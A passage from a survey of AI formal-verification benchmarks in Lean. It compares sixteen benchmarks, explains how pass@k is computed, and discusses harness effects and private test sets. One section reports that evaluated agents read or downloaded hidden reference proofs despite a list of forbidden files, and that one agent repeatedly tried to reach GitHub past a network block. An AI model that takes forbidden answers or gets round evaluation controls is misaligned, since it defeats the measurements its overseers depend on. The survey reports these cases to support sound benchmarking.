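Lean and its mathematics library change quickly, and a benchmark that nobody maintains may stop compiling within months. Updating it can change the tasks. When ProofNet appeared, the library had no definition of a "perfect set", a concept from topology, so ProofNet spelled out the conditions. ProofNet# uses the definition that the library has since added. A mathematician would treat the two versions as the same, but in Lean their equivalence has to be proved, and the newer version lets the prover use many existing lemmas.

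Different groups have also corrected the same benchmark separately. Papers often report a miniF2F score without naming the version, although the checkers found 13 certified defects in an early version of one Lean 4 edition and six in a later one. VERINA's creators dealt with 15 of the 16 problems that Feng and colleagues reported, so scores from before and after those corrections may be for different theorems. Such corrections can also change a task's difficulty, because strengthening a weak specification makes the task harder and a task with a false specification is impossible until it is corrected.

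Benchmark makers can prevent this confusion by numbering each release, listing its changes and pinning the versions of Lean and the library. But pinning an old version of Lean also keeps its bugs. The invalid DeepSeek proofs ran on Lean 4.9.0, which still had the `apply?` fault. A benchmark that needs an old version should also run the finished proofs through a separate, current checker, if one supports that version.

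### Errors outside the proof

None of these defences helps with a weak specification. Comparator would accept a proof of `alwaysEmpty_sorted`, and two kernels would confirm it.

The defences also don't cover Lean's runtime, so no check on the proofs would have found the buffer overflow that fuzzing exposed through lean-zip. This gap doesn't affect scores on a benchmark that only measures proof writing. But a program meant for people to run also needs tests of its compiled version, or a proof about its machine code like those for the OSS-Fuzz programs.

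## How the benchmarks compare, and how to read their scores

The table compares sixteen benchmarks. CoCo-Prover and EasyProver are agent systems that run on the model named next to them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the FVAPPS score in *VeriBase*, and Lwin (2026) measured the VeriSoftBench score in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. The table omits the OSS-Fuzz proofs because they never had a fixed set of tasks.

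| Benchmark | Source of the code | Author of the specification | Reference proof? | What the model writes | What counts as success | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Public Dafny programs | The programmers | Yes | Invariants and assertions | Dafny verifies any attempt | 89%, Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 |
| FVAPPS | Interview puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Code and proofs | Whole task proved | 76% of 100 tasks, GLM 5.2 with a theorem library, November 2026 |
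| CLEVER | HumanEval exercises | Researchers | No | Specification, code and proofs | Each step proved | 100% (proofs only), CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6-Terra, October 2026 |
| VERINA | Dafny exercises, students' Lean programs | Researchers and students | For 46 of 189 | Code, specification and proof, separately or together | Proofs, plus tests for specifications | 100% (proofs only), CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6-Terra, October 2026 |
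| Vericoding | Earlier benchmarks, some new tasks | People and models | For some | Code and proof | Any attempt passes | 95% of 423 Lean tasks, GPT-5.4 agent, May 2026 |
| AlgoVeri | Textbook algorithms | Experts | No | Code and proof | Valid proof, right algorithm | 100% resolved in Lean, EasyProver with Fable 5, October 2026 |
| AEGIS | Model-written Rust | A language model | No | Proof | Original statement proved | 52.7% of 2,000 statements, EasyProver with Fable 5, October 2026 |
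| s2n-bignum-bench | Amazon's assembly code | Amazon's engineers | Yes | Proof | HOL Light accepts it in time | 5.3%, GPT-5.3-Codex, March 2026 |
| NTP4VC | Verified C and Why3 programs | The developers, through a tool | None published | Proof | Any attempt passes | 98% proved, EasyProver with Fable 5, October 2026 |
| VeriSoftBench | 23 verified Lean projects | The projects' authors | Yes | Proof | Any attempt or repair passes | 100% of an easier 100-task subset, GPT-5.6 Sol and others, October 2026; 41% of all 500, Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 |
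| VeruSAGE-Bench | Eight verified Rust projects | The projects' authors | Yes | Proof | Verus accepts it, no cheating | 94%, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 |
| Dalek Bench | A Rust cryptography library | A verification project | Yes | Main proof and all helpers | Every proof in the task | 17% of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 |
| FVSpec | Python projects | Claude, from engineers' tests | No | Proofs or refutations | Every theorem resolved | 70% of easy and 49% of hard tasks, average of three models, 2026 |
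| Vero | 13 verified and 30 Python projects | The authors, or agents with human review | Not in Lean | Code and proofs | Every specification in a repository | 27 of 43, GPT-5.5, August 2026 |
| SWE-Proof | Python bug reports | Agents | Yes | Specification, verified program and patch | Judges accept the specification | 56%, Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 |
| VeriBench | Python programs | o3, with human review | Unclear | A complete Lean file | Combined score from 0 to 1 | 0.289, Codex with GPT-5.4, 2026 |

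The models worked under very different conditions, so the last column doesn't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The lowest percentage, for example, comes from a model that had one attempt per problem and couldn't test its proofs.

### Verified and unverified code

Many of the differences in the table depend on whether someone had already verified the code. If so, experts usually wrote the specification, and each task normally has a known proof. But most of these proofs are public, so models may have been trained on them.

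Ordinary Python projects have no such proofs to memorize, but someone has to supply the specifications. A language model wrote those in FVSpec and AEGIS, so some may be false and others may not describe the original program.

The two kinds of benchmark therefore have different weaknesses. Every task in VeruSAGE-Bench is provable, but a model may succeed partly because it memorized the proof. No model could have memorized the proofs for AEGIS, but some of the statements may be false, in which case no model could prove them.

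NTP4VC has some of the advantages of both. Its conditions come from verified programs, yet Xu and colleagues consider contamination very unlikely. Verification tools normally discard such conditions after use, and Why3 records which solver succeeded but not the solver's proof. Without the hints, solvers could no longer prove most of the selected conditions, so no proof had ever existed for most of the tasks. However, a few of the tasks turned out to be false.

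Reference proofs can also be missing where they would be most useful. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) found that all 46 of VERINA's reference proofs belong to tasks from its basic group. The median program is one line long for tasks with a reference proof and eight lines long for the others.

Even verified projects can have gaps in their proofs. Lwin checked 100 of the VeriSoftBench tasks and found six whose reference proofs depend on a `sorry` somewhere in the project, despite the benchmark's rule against this.

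Another risk of public proofs is that an agent may find them during the test. In some early runs, Lwin found answers almost identical to the hidden reference proofs. The logs showed that agents had read the proofs in other copies of the benchmark on the same computer or downloaded them. The agent's settings listed forbidden files, but it was running in a mode that ignored the list.

Lwin then blocked all network traffic except to the model's provider. In a later test, another system, Numina-Lean-Agent, tried to reach GitHub and similar sites 425 times across 26 of 86 tasks. The block stopped every request, so it isn't clear whether the agent would have found any proofs there.

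### What the percentage counts

In its best result on Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87% of individual specifications and completed 63% of repositories. The first figure is a better measure of how often the model can prove a single statement, and the second of whether it can finish a project.

Many recent scores also cover only part of a benchmark. Yao's 95.0% on Vericoding covers three groups of Lean tasks and excludes the rest, whose specifications had problems. The nine original models together solved 12.9%, 25.4% and 44.2% of the tasks in those groups, or about 31% overall. The improvement to 95.0% is very large, especially since the 31% combines the successes of nine models.

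The perfect scores on the VeriSoftBench subset are harder to generalize from. Of its 100 tasks, 47 come from one project and only five from the two largest projects. Those two projects supply 119 of the 500 tasks in the full benchmark, and their tasks are much harder. With the curated context, Gemini 3 Pro solved 17.6% of them and 47.6% of the others, according to Xin and colleagues. The subset also gives the model lemmas that the full benchmark hides. The full benchmark may therefore still be difficult for systems that score 100% on the subset.

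Scores also depend on which axioms a proof may use. In Lwin's system, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks under VeriSoftBench's own rules, but only 88 when Lwin allowed just Lean's three standard axioms. Like the reference proofs, the other 12 proofs used lemmas from the original projects that depend on a `sorry` or on compiled code, so they weren't attempts to cheat.

A score can also be too high to have come from the original version of a benchmark. Yao and colleagues report that CoCo-Prover solved 100% of both CLEVER and VERINA, counting a task as solved only when Lean accepts the theorem itself. But Aristotle had refuted 23 of VERINA's original theorems, and some of CLEVER's original specifications are impossible to meet. Yao and colleagues therefore probably used corrected versions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

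### Several attempts at one task

Most models don't succeed every time, so their scores rise with the number of attempts. To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and count the number c that succeed. Then:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed.

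Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. For k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only failures. So pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The same eight attempts give a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 1. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over all its tasks.

The simpler method of computing 1 − 0.75⁴ (about 0.68) from the 25% success rate gives results that are too low on average, because the 25% is only an estimate.

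Extra attempts help more when a model's successes are spread across many tasks than when it always solves the same few. If a model always solves the same quarter of the tasks, both pass@1 and pass@8 are 25%. If it has a 25% chance on every task, pass@1 is still 25%, but pass@8 is about 90%. Both patterns occur to some degree on NTP4VC. In Isabelle, the Minilang model rose from 2.1% with one attempt to 11.5% with eight, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose only from 1.7% to 3.0% in Lean.

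Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable for proofs, because the checker can pick out the valid one. The same doesn't hold for specifications. In four runs of SWE-Proof with the Nagini verifier, Claude succeeded at least once on 72% of the issues, but a developer with four different specifications would have no sure way to tell which was right.

An attempt is also hard to define. With repairs, a pass@8 score on VeriSoftBench may involve 32 versions of a proof, while an agent that works for hours and runs Lean hundreds of times counts as making only one attempt.

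### Why the harness matters

In October 2026, CoCo-Prover had a perfect score on VERINA. A month later, Zhang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max scored 58% to 67% on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used only the 81 advanced tasks, had the models write the code as well as the proofs, and stopped them after 30 minutes, so the lower scores don't show that these models are much worse than CoCo-Prover at writing proofs.

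Zhang and colleagues also tested models that could reuse earlier work. They had agents solve 3,835 other programming tasks in Lean and turn the useful parts of the solutions into a library with 3,239 theorems, at a cost of about $431. With this library, the three models scored 74% to 80%. A second library, made from VERINA's 108 basic tasks, raised GLM 5.2 to 89% but slightly lowered the scores of the other two. Because GLM 5.2 had help from similar tasks, its 89% isn't comparable with the score of a model working without a library.

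Experiments with a single model show the effect of the harness more directly. Yao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 189 VERINA theorems in four systems with the same spending limits:

| System | Theorems proved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own coding agent | 58.2% |
| Ax-Prover-Base, which retries after each error | 66.1% |
| Humanize, a more elaborate prover | 73.5% |
| CoCo-Prover | 100% |

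In ordinary coding agents, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 87.3%, much higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In CoCo-Prover, both models proved everything, at a total cost of about $80 for DeepSeek and $245 for GPT.

Scores can also differ a lot between ordinary coding agents. When Lwin ran GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort on the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, it solved 67 in the coding agent OpenCode and 93 in OpenAI's Codex. Adding Lwin's own system, which provides search tools and a separate reviewer, raised the OpenCode result to 70 and the Codex result to 100. The limits on attempts weren't identical and Lwin ran each setup only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between OpenCode and Codex.

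Spending more money doesn't always help. Claude Fable 5 solved 96 of these tasks for $157 in Claude Code. In Numina-Lean-Agent, which gave it one long attempt per task instead of up to eight shorter ones, it solved 86 for $2,011.

The apparent gap between two systems can also depend on the budget limit. Yao and colleagues counted how many of the 427 tasks in CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri each system would have solved at every limit up to $30 per task. With GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex solved few more tasks beyond about $5, while CoCo-Prover eventually solved 419.

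Average costs can also be misleading, because a system can lower its average by giving up early or cheating on the hardest tasks. Yao and colleagues therefore compared costs only on tasks that both systems had solved.

Some recorded failures have nothing to do with the model. Lwin found 229 false failure records caused by login errors. In the Numina test, another 16 failed tasks had used no tokens because an account had reached its spending limit or a login had expired. All five tasks in one affected batch succeeded when Lwin reran them.

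None of the sixteen benchmarks has a proper human baseline, so we can't compare the models' scores with how well people do under the same conditions. The closest is one volunteer's attempt at a single FVAPPS task. Reference proofs show that experts could solve a task eventually, but not how long they took or how many other experts would have failed. The 5.3% on s2n-bignum-bench is especially hard to judge because nobody has measured how many of the benchmark's proofs an expert could write without running HOL Light.

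### Private test sets

One way to avoid contamination is to keep the tasks secret. Galois' *Metron* describes a benchmark that the company is building with Kestrel Institute, which specializes in generating verified software, and Kry10, which works on systems based on seL4. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is funding the project. Experts will write the tasks about software for industrial use, and the problem set will stay private. The tools and scoring methods will be open, so that AI companies can use them in training.

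Galois also wants scores that measure more than whether a proof passed, such as how well a model breaks down a problem, keeps track of invariants and recovers from mistakes. These scores might separate models that all get zero on a task under an all-or-nothing rule like Dalek Bench's. Metron was still in development in June 2026, and no results seem to be public yet.

When a benchmark's tasks are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults. Sosso and colleagues could audit CLEVER's specifications only because CLEVER is public. Metron's developers will have to find such faults themselves or show the tasks to reviewers they trust. Private tasks also don't stay completely secret, since testing a commercial model normally means sending them to the company that runs it.

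Mathematics already has a private benchmark of this kind, *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026). It contains 200 problems from graduate textbooks and exams, with statements that experts wrote in Lean. Models could search Lean's mathematics library and run code for up to 40 turns per problem. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5%, and the next best solved 18.5%.

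According to Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), four systems had reached 100% on the current version of the benchmark by October 29: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, Logical Intelligence's specialized prover.

The two results aren't directly comparable. The current leaderboard uses 100 private problems instead of 200, and Vals AI warns against comparing its scores with those from earlier versions. But the new version doesn't seem to be much easier, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February 2026, scores only 26% on it. So most of the rise since March probably reflects better models.

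The models probably didn't succeed by memorizing Lean proofs, because the problems' Lean statements were private. They may still have seen proofs in ordinary language of the same results, since the problems come from textbooks and exams. Their success shows that they can write Lean proofs that nobody has published, but not that they could have come up with the mathematics themselves.

This makes it more plausible that recent gains on public verification benchmarks are also mostly real. But it can't rule out memorization on any particular benchmark, and proofs about software often depend on definitions that aren't in any textbook.

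ProofBench scores depend on the harness, even though the problems are private. DeepSeek V4 scores 16% because it usually runs out of turns without submitting a proof, although nearly all the proofs it does submit are correct. AlephProver solved 99 problems with a limit of $75 per problem. Logical Intelligence then asked for a second run with a limit of $500, and AlephProver solved the last problem for $113. Vals AI ran every other system only once. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, notes that each model appears at a single effort setting, so some models might do better at another.

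Secrecy also didn't keep ProofBench difficult for long. The best score rose from about a third to 100% in seven months, so the number of problems solved no longer distinguishes the top systems.
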